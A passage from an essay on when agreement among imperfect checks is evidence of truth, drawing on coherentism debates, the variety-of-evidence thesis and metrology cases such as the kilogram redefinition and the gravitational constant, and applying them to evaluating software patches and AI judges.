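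That is correct if a liar picks one of the nine wrong suspects at random. A witness names Smith with probability 1/2 if Smith is guilty, but only 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 if somebody else is. The likelihood ratio is 9, so one report raises the probability from 10% to 50%, two raise it to 90%, and three to about 99%.

But these witnesses did have individual credibility, since the first report alone raised the probability. Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that a witness with no credibility in this case would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Twenty such witnesses would leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 10%.

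Witnesses can be fairly unreliable and still have some credibility. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being a liar. One report then raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 20%, so the report is still probably false. But five such reports raise it to about 86%. BonJour was therefore right that reports can add up to strong evidence even when each is more likely to be false than true.

Roche thinks this is all BonJour meant. On this reading, BonJour counted a report as lacking credibility if it left the claim no more than 50% likely, however likely the claim had been before. BonJour and Lewis may then have meant different things by "credibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this definition unusual and doubts that it is the most charitable reading of BonJour. He gradually gave up coherentism anyway.

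The example also shows why agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Most checks on a patch return a pass or a fail, so there is only one wrong answer, and two careless checks can easily both give it. If two people independently calculate the same number to four digits, their agreement is much stronger evidence, because they could have reached thousands of other numbers. This advantage shrinks if some wrong answers are more common than others, such as the one that results from forgetting a factor of two.

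### Can coherentism survive the result?

Roche accepts the formal result but denies that it refutes coherentism. Coherentists say that only other beliefs can justify a belief, but this doesn't commit them to saying that no belief has individual credibility. Roche adapts an example of BonJour's in which Norman believes that the President is in New York City. His belief comes from reliable clairvoyance, but he has no idea that he has this power and has no other evidence for the belief. An observer who knew about the power would consider the President more likely to be in New York after learning what Norman believes. The belief therefore has individual credibility, but a coherentist can still say that it is not justified.

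In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche separates coherentists from weak foundationalists in the same way. Weak foundationalists hold that some beliefs have a little justification without support from others. Roche suggests that a fair test of coherence should start from ignorance about whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are reliable. If ignorance means that reliable and unreliable are equally likely, and there are many ways to be wrong, each belief will have some credibility, as the witnesses against Smith did. Olsson thinks this gives up the feature that was supposed to distinguish BonJour's theory from Lewis's.

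Roche's distinction seems right, but it is not much help to people who rely on checks. Maintainers who have a good test suite but no evidence that it is good are in Norman's position. They can't appeal to the suite's credibility when they decide whether to merge a patch.

Another response is to deny that the reports must be conditionally independent. Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of that name, notes that agreement could support a claim even if no report were credible on its own, provided the reports were more closely related when true than when false. For example, suppose two checks each pass half of the sound outputs and half of the unsound ones. They always agree about sound outputs but are independent on unsound ones, so 50% of sound outputs and 25% of unsound ones pass both checks. If 10% of outputs are sound, passing both checks raises the probability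 that an output is sound to about 18%, although passing only one known check would leave it at 10% if the other's result were unknown.

Huemer sees no clearer way for a coherentist to justify this assumption than to justify the original ones. A shared flaw creates the opposite pattern, making the checks more closely related on unsound outputs than on sound ones. This seems the more likely danger for checks with a common origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer later decided that his 1997 refutation of coherentism was mistaken, and proposed weaker versions of the first two conditions that are compatible with the third. He showed that agreement can support a claim under these conditions, but not that it must.

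Poston objects to the probabilistic set-up itself. He argues that a single report from an unknown witness is no reason to believe anything, but that agreement can reveal that the witnesses are credible. To represent this, he uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that scores sets of claims by how well they explain one another. With one witness, the hypothesis that the witness is truthful scores the same as the hypothesis that the witness is misleading. With two witnesses who agree and have not been observed in contact, the hypothesis that both are truthful scores highest.

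This result depends on Poston's assumption that two misleading witnesses would agree only if they had colluded. That is reasonable if there are many false stories to choose from, but two checks can pass the same bad patch without any collusion. Olsson's proof also still applies to the example. If the reports are conditionally independent and their agreement raises the probability of the claim, at least one of them must be able to change that probability alone.

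The formal result eases the regress of proxies, because no check has to serve as a final ground truth. The checks only need to be independent and to pass sound outputs more often than unsound ones. But the weaker the checks, the more of them the project needs. If each passes 60% of sound outputs and 50% of unsound ones, it takes 29 independent passes to raise the probability that an output is sound from 10% to over 95%. A sound output would pass all 29 less than once in a million times, so the maintainers would have to weigh passes against failures. They would also need 29 checks with no common blind spot, which is probably harder to arrange than a few better checks.

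People also need a reason to believe that these conditions hold. Olsson complained that Lewis gave no way to determine how credible a memory is, and that nobody had shown that memories are independent. Memories influence one another, since a person who "remembers" one thing is more likely to remember others that fit it. Huemer replied that explaining how beliefs could be justified may be enough against a sceptic, if the sceptic has the burden of proof. The maintainers need more, because whether the likelihood ratio is 3 or 1.2 affects which patches they should merge.

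### Why more varied evidence can confirm less

If independence is valuable, a project that can run one more check should presumably choose a different kind of check rather than repeat an old one. The general principle, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis is not a theorem of probability, although many philosophers once considered it a truism.

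The exceptions arise because people are usually unsure how reliable their sources are. A report is then evidence about the source as well as about the hypothesis. Two reports from one source can show that the source is consistent, and in some cases this raises the probability of the hypothesis more than a report from a second source would.

Bovens and Hartmann found the first of these exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth is. They compared two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. When both reports concern the same testable consequence of the hypothesis, the two instruments confirm the hypothesis more strongly only if (1 − a)(1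 − r) is less than 1/2.

This can fail, for example, when r and a are both 20%, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 10%, and the instruments test it directly. Positive reports from two separate instruments then raise the probability to 36%, while two from the same instrument raise it to 45%. A randomizer would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so a repeated positive is good evidence that the instrument is not a randomizer, and in this model an instrument that isn't a randomizer is always right. The exception cannot occur if the instrument is initially more likely than not to be reliable.

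Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that few unreliable sources in science behave like this. An economist who calculates a correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer twice, even if the correlation is misleading. Claveau also discussed the OPERA experiment, which seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected a systematic error in the set-up, so repeating the result with the same equipment would not have reassured them.

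Claveau therefore replaced the randomizer with a source that has a fixed bias, so it gives either only positive reports or only negative ones. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, because it was bound to match the first. With the numbers used above, two reports from one source leave the probability at 20%, while reports from two independent sources still raise it to 36%. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds without exception in this comparison.

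An AI judge can make both random and systematic errors. Its verdict may vary from run to run because the underlying model's output is partly random, and repeating the question helps detect this. But if the judge has a fixed tendency to approve tidy code, ten identical verdicts on a tidy patch provide little more evidence than one.

Sources can also be partly independent, as when a second neutrino experiment, ICARUS, used the same beam as OPERA but a different detector. When Claveau extended his model to cover degrees of independence, some exceptions returned, but only when initial trust in each source was below 18%. More independence always made it less likely that both positive reports came from biased sources. But it could also make it less likely that either came from a reliable source, and for very untrustworthy sources the second effect was sometimes larger.

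Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's measure of independence is flawed because it sometimes produces negative probabilities. Landes replaced it with a simpler measure that varies linearly from full dependence to full independence, and the exceptions in Claveau's model disappeared. Some of those exceptions had involved no negative probabilities, and Landes attributes them to the peculiar shape of Claveau's measure. That is a reasonable argument for the simpler measure, but it doesn't prove that partial independence can never produce exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann's original exception also remains.

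A third model allows for both random error and bias. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, assume that even a reliable source makes occasional mistakes, and that a biased source tends to give positive reports but doesn't always do so. They have in mind drug trials whose sponsors want a particular result. In this model, agreeing reports from one source can raise a hypothesis's probability more than agreeing reports from two, if biased sources have a higher ratio of true positives to false positives than reliable ones.

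For example, suppose a reliable trial detects 80% of effective drugs and wrongly approves 5% of ineffective ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. A biased trial detects every effective drug and wrongly approves 6% of ineffective ones, a ratio of almost 17. Two positive reports from one source suggest that it is biased, and a biased source's positive reports are slightly better evidence in this case. If a source is equally likely to be either kind, the likelihood ratio is about 269 for two positive reports from one source and 268 for one from each of two sources.

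The advantage is tiny and depends on the bias being mild. If the biased trial wrongly approved 30% of ineffective drugs, two sources would do better, by 26 to 18. Osimani and Landes therefore conclude, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

A more worrying exception can arise when researchers use the same source to test different consequences of a hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier describe a case in which the source is 75% likely to be reliable and has a fixed bias if it is not. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Each of its testable consequences occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report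 from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%.

The second report lowers confidence because even a true hypothesis would rarely have both consequences. The probability that the source has a positive bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first positive report and to 67% after the second. Something similar could happen with an AI judge that praises a patch for one rare virtue after another. The first compliment might be informative, but by the second it is reasonable to suspect that the judge praises everything.

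Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". It still seems a good rule for choosing a new source, since in these models the exceptions require either a lot of distrust or a very mild bias. It is less safe for deciding how many different questions to ask one source.

### Ruling out rival explanations

These models treat variety mainly as independence between sources. Another approach starts from other possible explanations of the results so far. Claveau notes that Paul Horwich connected the variety of a set of evidence with its power to count against alternative hypotheses. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach applied a similar idea to robustness analysis, arguing that a new check helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement.

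In the neutrino experiments, the early arrival times could have come from faster neutrinos or from a fault in OPERA's detector, and repeating the experiment would not have distinguished these explanations. ICARUS could distinguish them because it had its own detector, but it shared OPERA's beam and so could not rule out every problem with the beam. The official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector.

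Under Schupbach's approach, a check can be worth adding even if it looks almost worthless on its own. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 90 have a flaw that the existing checks miss. After three passes, an output has a 42% chance of being sound, and most of the remaining bad outputs have the flaw. A fourth check of the same kind would slightly reduce that chance. The project might instead find a different check that passes 90% of sound outputs and 90% of ordinary bad ones, but only 20% of those with the flaw.

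This check misses most bad outputs, so used alone it would raise the probability of soundness only from 10% to about 11%. Used after the other three, it raises the probability from 42% to 72%. To find such a check, the maintainers would have to ask what could have made the first three checks agree about a bad patch, and then look for a check that would react differently. They would never find it by ranking candidates on overall accuracy.

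Passing the new check rules out a rival explanation only if that explanation made a failure likely. If the maintainers suspect that everyone has misread the bug report, a new reviewer who works from the same report won't settle the matter, however different that reviewer is in other ways. Repeating the new check many times won't help much either if it always misses the same flawed outputs.

Someone must also think of a rival explanation before a check can eliminate it. Until Wade's beetle experiment, nobody had compared the assumptions behind the twelve models of group selection, so nobody had built a model to test whether those assumptions explained the models' agreement. When a check eliminates a rival, the rival's probability is divided among all the remaining explanations, including any that nobody has listed. Ruling out three known causes of false agreement is therefore good evidence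 for a patch only if an unknown fourth cause was unlikely to begin with.

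## How measurement science reaches accuracy without a known true value

To judge how much weight an agreement deserves, people need to know how accurate each check is. Metrology, the science of measurement, has to assess accuracy without known right answers to compare against. Mari and Giordani explain in *Modeling measurement* that the profession's official guide, first published in 1993, treats the true value of a quantity as unknowable. A measurement result therefore consists of a value and an uncertainty, which describes the spread of values that people could reasonably assign to the quantity. Physicists have still measured some constants to nine or more significant figures by comparing imperfect instruments with one another, though such comparisons have also misled them.

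### Choosing a thermometer

An early thermometer maker could mark the level of a liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so two such thermometers will agree at 0 and 100 degrees but not at 50. If we ask which liquid expands evenly, "there is no thermometer to settle that question", as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it. The test would compare each liquid's volume with its temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust.

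Philosophers call this circle the problem of coordination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists adopted one as the standard. Scientists still had experimental reasons for their choice. Tal (2013) points out in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that they settled on air in the mid-nineteenth century after detailed experiments on how well different thermometers reproduced their results.

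The French physicist Victor Regnault did much of this work in the 1840s, and the philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Regnault reasoned that a body has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Those made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass expands along with the mercury. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities.

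Regnault could run this test without knowing a single true temperature. But it can only rule instruments out, since thermometers that all make the same mistake will pass. People could test an AI judge in a similar way by rewording its instructions or renaming the variables in a patch. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but a verdict that stays the same could still be wrong.

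Agreement between instruments of different types can remove some of the remaining circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the worry that nobody can use a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated, because the thermometer itself relies on that expansion. The solution is to calibrate it against a thermometer that works on another principle, such as one that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume.

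### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the longer history epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists use their existing standards to build better ones, then use the better ones to correct the originals.

The measurement of temperature began with the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that fluids generally expanded when things felt warmer, so they built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. At first, people had reason to trust thermoscopes only because they mostly matched what people felt. But people came to trust the thermoscope over their own sensations when the two disagreed. For example, a deep cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but instruments show the reverse. Thermometers then added numbers, which let people compare readings from different places and test theories of heat. Those theories helped scientists build better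 thermometers.

This is a practical answer to the regress of proxies, since no stage needs a perfect starting point. But the new standard must agree with the old one most of the time, and there must be some reason to prefer it where they differ. People would have had no reason to adopt a thermoscope that contradicted their senses everywhere. Where the two differed, they had reason to prefer the thermoscope because it gave more regular results across places and observers.

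### World time as an average of clocks

Scientists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular kind of radiation from a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero. Nobody can observe an atom at absolute zero, so physicists use models to correct their clocks' readings. Isaac (2019) describes the rest of the process in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, drawing on a study by Tal. The best caesium clocks are too complex to run continuously, so laboratories use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks. Metrologists then calculate Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) retrospectively as a weighted average of the simpler clocks' readings. A clock gets more weight if it has agreed closely with previous calculations of UTC.

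This could reward agreement for its own sake. In a simplified scheme with four clocks, one keeps perfect time and the other three share a fault that makes them gain 10 nanoseconds a day. With equal weights, the average gains 7.5 nanoseconds a day, which is 2.5 away from each faulty clock and 7.5 away from the good one. If each clock's new weight is the inverse square of its distance from the average, each faulty clock gets nine times the weight of the good one, and the average gains 9.6 nanoseconds a day. After another round, each faulty clock has 729 times the weight of the good one. The good clock then has less than 0.1% of the total weight, and the average gains almost exactly 10 nanoseconds a day.

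The real calculation is more sophisticated, but any scheme that uses only the clocks' agreement with one another has this weakness. Isaac answers that UTC also depends on checks against caesium standards. If the average second differs from the caesium standards' second, metrologists can correct it, however well the ordinary clocks agree. The caesium standards are an anchor, meaning a quality signal that comes from outside a set of checks and can expose errors the checks share. Metrologists must still compare these standards with one another and test whether their stated uncertainties are compatible, so the standards are not a final ground truth.

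A software project would be using the simplified scheme if it gave more say to reviewers who usually sided with the majority. To notice that the majority was wrong, it would need a check like the caesium standards, such as a record of which patches later caused trouble.

### Four routes to the Avogadro constant

Thermometers of the same type are very similar to each other, and so are atomic clocks. In the early twentieth century, physicists compared methods that had much less in common to estimate the Avogadro constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance (about 12 grams for carbon). Four of these methods appear below, with values from the period.

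| Phenomenon | Main assumptions | Particles per mole |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid (Jean Perrin) | The grains behave like very large molecules, as Einstein's theory describes | about 6.8 × 10²³ |
| Charged oil drops in air (Robert Millikan) | Charge comes in equal units, and Stokes's law gives the drag on a small sphere | 6.06 × 10²³ |
| Black-body radiation, the glow of an ideal hot object (Max Planck) | Matter emits energy in fixed amounts that depend on frequency | about 6.2 × 10²³ |
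| The blue of the sky | Separate air molecules scatter sunlight, and blue light most | about 6 × 10²³ |

Millikan measured the charge on a single electron. Chemists already knew that a mole of electrons carries about 96,500 coulombs, so he could divide this by his value of 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs to get the number of electrons in a mole. Isaac points out that Brownian motion was Perrin's evidence but only a source of noise for Millikan. A mistake in Einstein's theory of Brownian motion would have ruined Perrin's estimate but hardly affected Millikan's.

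The routes were not fully independent, since Perrin also used Stokes's law to find the size of his grains. Their results agreed only to within about 15%, but that is still impressive because they could have differed by factors of a thousand.

Agreement this loose could not reveal smaller errors. Millikan had used too low a value for the viscosity of air, which made his Avogadro constant nearly 1% too high. Physicists noticed only when X-ray measurements of crystals became precise enough to reveal the discrepancy. The new method exposed the error because it didn't involve air.

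Isaac takes the agreement to support the number, which none of the four calculations assumed. All four do assume that matter consists of particles, so by the standard that Levins applied to models, they do not test that assumption. Other philosophers infer more from the agreement. Wesley Salmon argued that it must have a common cause, the existence of the particles. This seems a good argument, since it would be odd for four calculations to agree on the number of things that don't exist. But it is an inference to the best explanation, which requires more than the agreement itself.

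### The acceptance rule for the kilogram

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Nobody could discover that the cylinder weighed more or less than a kilogram, because it was one by definition. Metrologists wanted to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, which links a particle's energy to its frequency in quantum physics. They would give the constant an exact value, and any laboratory with the right equipment could then produce a kilogram. But first they had to measure the constant in terms of the old kilogram, so that the new one would match it.

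The *SI Brochure* (2021), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), describes two independent methods that link the Planck constant to mass. A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force, which physicists measure using electrical standards that depend on the Planck constant. The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere made almost entirely of the isotope silicon-28. Physicists measure the sphere's volume and use X-rays to find the spacing of its atoms. From these they calculate how many atoms it contains and add up their masses, which they know in terms of the Planck constant.

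The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities, or CCM, advises on when such a change is safe. CCM (2013) set four conditions:

1. At least three independent experiments, including work with both methods, must give consistent values of the Planck constant, with relative standard uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million.
2. At least one result must have an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 100 million.
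3. Laboratories must compare the mass standards used in the experiments as directly as possible with the cylinder near Paris.
4. Metrologists must validate the procedures for producing and distributing the new kilogram.

On a kilogram, 5 parts in 100 million is 50 micrograms, roughly the weight of an eyelash. Requiring both methods matters as much as the number of experiments, because three Kibble balances could share a fault. The third condition guards against a less obvious shared error. Both methods need an ordinary metal weight for comparison, and many laboratories had calibrated theirs against the BIPM's working copies of the cylinder. When the BIPM compared those copies with the original in 2014, it found they had drifted by about 35 micrograms. Every experiment that relied on them would have been wrong by the same amount, and comparing the experiments would not have revealed the error.

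The results came in over the next few years. *Measurement of the Planck constant* (2017) reports that the Kibble balance at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave a value of 6.626069934 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, with an uncertainty of 13 parts in a billion, well inside the stricter limit. The team made over 10,000 weighings, with masses from half a kilogram to two kilograms. Varying the mass let them measure how the current needed to hold it up affected the balance's magnet.

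CCM (2017) declared the conditions met and recommended going ahead. But its restatement of the first condition omits the word "consistent", and it reports that the most recent precise results failed the chi-squared test, which compares the scatter of results with their stated uncertainties. The committee expected the combined value to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. NIST reported that the new data lowered the recommended value by 15 parts in a billion. Since May 2019 the Planck constant has been fixed at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s. This is about 33 parts in a billion above NIST's own measurement, a difference of about 2.4 times that measurement's stated uncertainty.

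The decision is hard to fault on practical grounds, since few people need to know a kilogram to within 30 micrograms. But even with a written rule, the committee had to use judgement. It didn't quite get the consistency it had asked for, and decided that the remaining disagreement was tolerable.

Laboratories that can produce a kilogram still disagree by more than their stated uncertainties, so CCM asked them to correct their results to an international consensus value until the scatter matches those uncertainties. Without this correction, two countries could issue conflicting certificates for the same weight. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) describes the latest comparison, which ran from September 2024 to December 2025. Ten institutes took part, six with Kibble balances, three with silicon spheres and one with a joule balance, a related electrical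 device.

The consensus value combines the last three comparisons. Laboratories must now subtract 12 micrograms from mass values based on the old cylinder, up from 7 under the previous consensus value. The standard uncertainty is 20 micrograms, so a change of 5 is unremarkable. But using the consensus value makes certificates agree whether or not it is right, so their agreement is not evidence that it is.

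The underlying measurements remain separate, which is an improvement over relying on a single metal cylinder. *The Silent Benefactor* (2025), written partly at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, calls this an intrinsic redundancy because many countries maintain their own version of a unit and users can calibrate against any of them.

### The Birge ratio

The chi-squared test needs no true value. Suppose that three laboratories weigh the same object and find it 10, 20 and 60 micrograms heavier than a kilogram. Each reports a standard uncertainty of 10 micrograms, which means that about two-thirds of such results should fall within 10 micrograms of the truth. The average is 30. The calculation divides each result's distance from the average by its uncertainty, squares it, and adds up the squares:

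χ² = (−20/10)² + (−10/10)² + (30/10)² = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14

If the uncertainties are right and the errors independent, this total should be about n − 1 for n results, which here is 2. It is one less than the number of results because the average comes from the same data. A total of 14 or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, expresses the excess as a single factor:

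R = √(χ² / (n − 1)) = √(14/2) ≈ 2.6

So the results scatter about 2.6 times as widely as they should. If nobody can find the cause, a common response is to multiply every uncertainty by this factor. The average stays at 30 micrograms, but its uncertainty rises from about 6 to about 15.

Unequal uncertainties require a weighted average, and results that share equipment require a version of the formula that allows for their correlation. Some organisations choose the factor differently. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, enlarges the uncertainties until every result is within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the recommended value. A factor of 1.5 would be enough in this example.

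Enlarging every uncertainty is a crude remedy because it treats all the laboratories alike. The third laboratory may have made a mistake while the other two were fine, or it may be the only one that was right, and the ratio cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot detect an error that all the laboratories share. If every result were 50 micrograms higher, the ratio would still be 2.6. A ratio near 1 therefore means only that the results differ by about as much as the laboratories expected.

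### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, determines how strongly two masses attract each other. Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in 1798 with a torsion balance, in which small masses hang from a thin wire and larger masses nearby pull on them. The twist of the wire shows the size of this tiny force. According to NIST, many recent measurements of G still differ by about one part in 10,000, too much for routine experimental error to explain.

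Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated a Birge ratio of 3.6 for the 16 measurements behind the recommended value of the gravitational constant. If the stated uncertainties were right, the probability of so much scatter would be about 10⁻³³. CODATA multiplies the uncertainties by 3.9. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) kept both this factor and the recommended value from the 2018 edition because there were no new measurements.

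Results can look robust because different methods and instruments agree within one laboratory, yet still disagree with results from elsewhere. In 2001, a team at the BIPM measured the gravitational constant, G, with a torsion balance in two ways. They first let the wire twist and measured the angle, then held the balance still with an electrical force and measured the voltage this took. As Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues recount in *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM torsion balance*, the two methods gave consistent values, but these were significantly higher than other researchers had found. The BIPM then built a second balance, whose results, published in 2013, agreed with those of the first.

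In 2016 the BIPM shipped the second balance to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger spent a decade repeating the experiment. He worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards the French one, so he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses. Schlamminger could not calculate his value of G until he opened an envelope containing the number. He nearly opened it in 2022, but stopped when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024.

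NIST's result did not match the French one. Its April 2026 announcement gives G as 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235% below the French value. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* reports that this is closer to the officially recommended value. The size of the mismatch is slightly unclear, because the abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 × 10⁻¹¹, which differs from the announced figure by about as much as the stated uncertainty. With either figure, a careful team using the same balance in a different place got a different answer, and nobody yet knows why.

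Kumar found a clue in the disagreements within the NIST data. NIST measured G with copper masses and again with sapphire ones, using both of the French methods each time. For copper, letting the wire twist gave a value 57 parts per million higher than holding it still, and for sapphire the gap was 150. If one method had a calibration error of a fixed percentage, the two gaps should be the same. If some unknown effect instead added a constant torque (twisting force) of about 1.9 piconewton metres, the gaps would be about 61 and 137 parts per million, close to what NIST found. The sapphire gap would be larger because the gravitational torque on the sapphire masses is less than half that on the copper ones, so the added torque is a larger fraction of it.

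This is what Wimsatt meant by explaining where agreement fails. Kumar's analysis gives experimenters something specific to look for, though it does not identify the source of the extra torque or show which method it affects. They would not have had this clue if NIST had published only an average. With the balance held still, the copper and sapphire results differ by about 150 parts per million, several times their stated uncertainties, although NIST's announcement describes them as virtually identical.

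Enlarging the uncertainties is a fair way to describe a field with unexplained errors, but it also means that a new result can be quite wrong without standing out. Kumar asked whether the new NIST result was surprising given the earlier measurements, leaving out the BIPM's second one because it came from the same line of equipment. With the stated uncertainties, the result was extremely unlikely. After Kumar enlarged all the uncertainties about threefold to match the historical scatter, it looked ordinary.

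### Agreement on the wrong speed of light

With G, people can at least see from the scatter that something is wrong. The speed of light is a more worrying case because there was little scatter. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements and recommended values of several constants with later, more precise ones, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their uncertainties. In 1941 Birge, for whom the Birge ratio is named, recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value, 299,792.458, is higher by about four times that uncertainty.

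Birge had read the data correctly. A major experiment published in 1935 had put the speed of light at 299,774 kilometres per second, and another in 1941 gave 299,776. These results agreed well within their stated uncertainties, so his own ratio would have been reassuring. After the Second World War, physicists using radar and microwave equipment got values about 16 kilometres per second higher, which revealed the error. In 1983 metrologists fixed the speed of light exactly and used it to define the metre.

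The older methods may have shared some physical error, but agreement can also arise from the way people look for mistakes. As Birge later explained, a precise experiment has many faults at first, so its early results are often far from the accepted value. The experimenter removes the faults one by one and tends to stop when the result looks right. Every correction may be genuine, but the decision to stop depends on the accepted value, so the new result is no longer independent of the old ones. Schlamminger's sealed envelope prevents this because the experimenter doesn't know the result and so can't use it to decide when to stop.

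### What convergence shows

Chang, van Fraassen and Tal all defend forms of coherentism about measurement, which is related to coherence theories of justification. They argue that because nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself, a measurement is good to the extent that it fits with other measurements and with theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this fit into two requirements. The assumptions behind a measurement must agree with background theory, which helps ensure that scientists are measuring the right quantity. The results must also agree across instruments, environments and models, so that scientists can attribute them to the object rather than the equipment.

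Chang accepts that measurement improves but denies that this can mean getting closer to the truth, which he considers beyond our reach. Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who claims to check a measurement against reality imagines a god-like view from which they could see nature and the instruments separately. Tal argues that the stability of UTC is real empirical knowledge, but primarily about how clocks behave. He thinks it is a mistake to try to divide that stability into a part due to nature and a part due to people.

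Isaac accepts their history but not their conclusion. He defends fixed-point realism, the view that successful measurements reveal stable points in the world, and the distances between them, even if scientists are wrong about what those points are. Theories of heat may change completely, but the distance between the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen will stay the same.

Isaac's argument depends on the difference between measuring and classifying. When astronomers find an awkward object such as Pluto, they can redraw the category of planets to exclude it. Experimenters can't adjust numbers this way, because the distance between 99 and 101 was settled before anyone applied it to temperature. Early experimenters found that water seemed to boil at different temperatures in different vessels, and they chose the vessels that gave the steadiest readings. Isaac answers the suspicion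 that they arranged the evidence to suit themselves by arguing that no choice of vessel would have produced steady readings if nature had not been stable there.

The gravitational constant supports Isaac, because physicists have wanted their values of G to agree for decades and the values still differ. The speed of light counts against him, since physicists' expectations probably helped to produce closer agreement than the evidence justified. Isaac could reply that the speed was a fixed point all along, and that Birge was wrong only about the last few digits. That seems right, but it means that convergence justifies trusting only the digits that methods with different assumptions share, provided that nobody steered the results towards one another.

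Both sides therefore recommend much the same practice and disagree mainly about how to describe its success. A more practical difficulty is that Isaac's argument covers only quantities with meaningful distances between values. He explicitly excludes procedures that sort things into categories, so the argument doesn't cover a pass or fail verdict on a patch. If the checks disagree about what counts as a good patch, the maintainers can redraw the boundary until the checks agree, much as astronomers did with planets.

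There may also be no single quantity to converge on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt doubt whether one scale can capture concepts such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme, which have many sides and change with context. Tal doubts that the process that worked for temperature will work for well-being questionnaires, where ethical questions affect what researchers ought to measure. Patch quality seems closer to these cases than to the mass of a silicon sphere. Some parts of it, such as how fast the code runs, are ordinary measurable quantities, and convergence should be most informative about those.

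All the successes in this history also depend on the assumption that the quantity does not respond to being measured in a way that depends on the result people want. This is so natural in physics that people rarely state it. Instruments do disturb what they measure. A cold thermometer cools the water slightly, and the current in a Kibble balance affects the magnet. But these disturbances follow the same laws whoever is measuring, so physicists can study and subtract them. When CCM published its conditions in 2013, it gave laboratories a reason to improve their experiments, but it could not change the Planck constant. By contrast, maintainers who publish their tests may well change the patches they receive.

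## Estimating the checks' error rates from their own agreement

The maintainers can use the witness model to turn agreement into a probability only if they know how often each check passes sound work and how often it passes unsound work. They have no answer key to score the checks against, but statisticians showed decades ago that people can often estimate these rates from how often the checks agree with one another. The estimates can be very good if the checks make independent mistakes, but badly misleading otherwise.

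Medicine needed such methods early, because doctors often can't be certain whether a patient has a disease. Walter and Irwig note that about a third of medical articles on diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard, medicine's term for an answer key. They warn against assuming that one method, such as a senior clinician's judgement, never errs, because every mistake the clinician makes then counts against the other methods. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers score it against a physician's opinion.

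### Dawid and Skene's two steps

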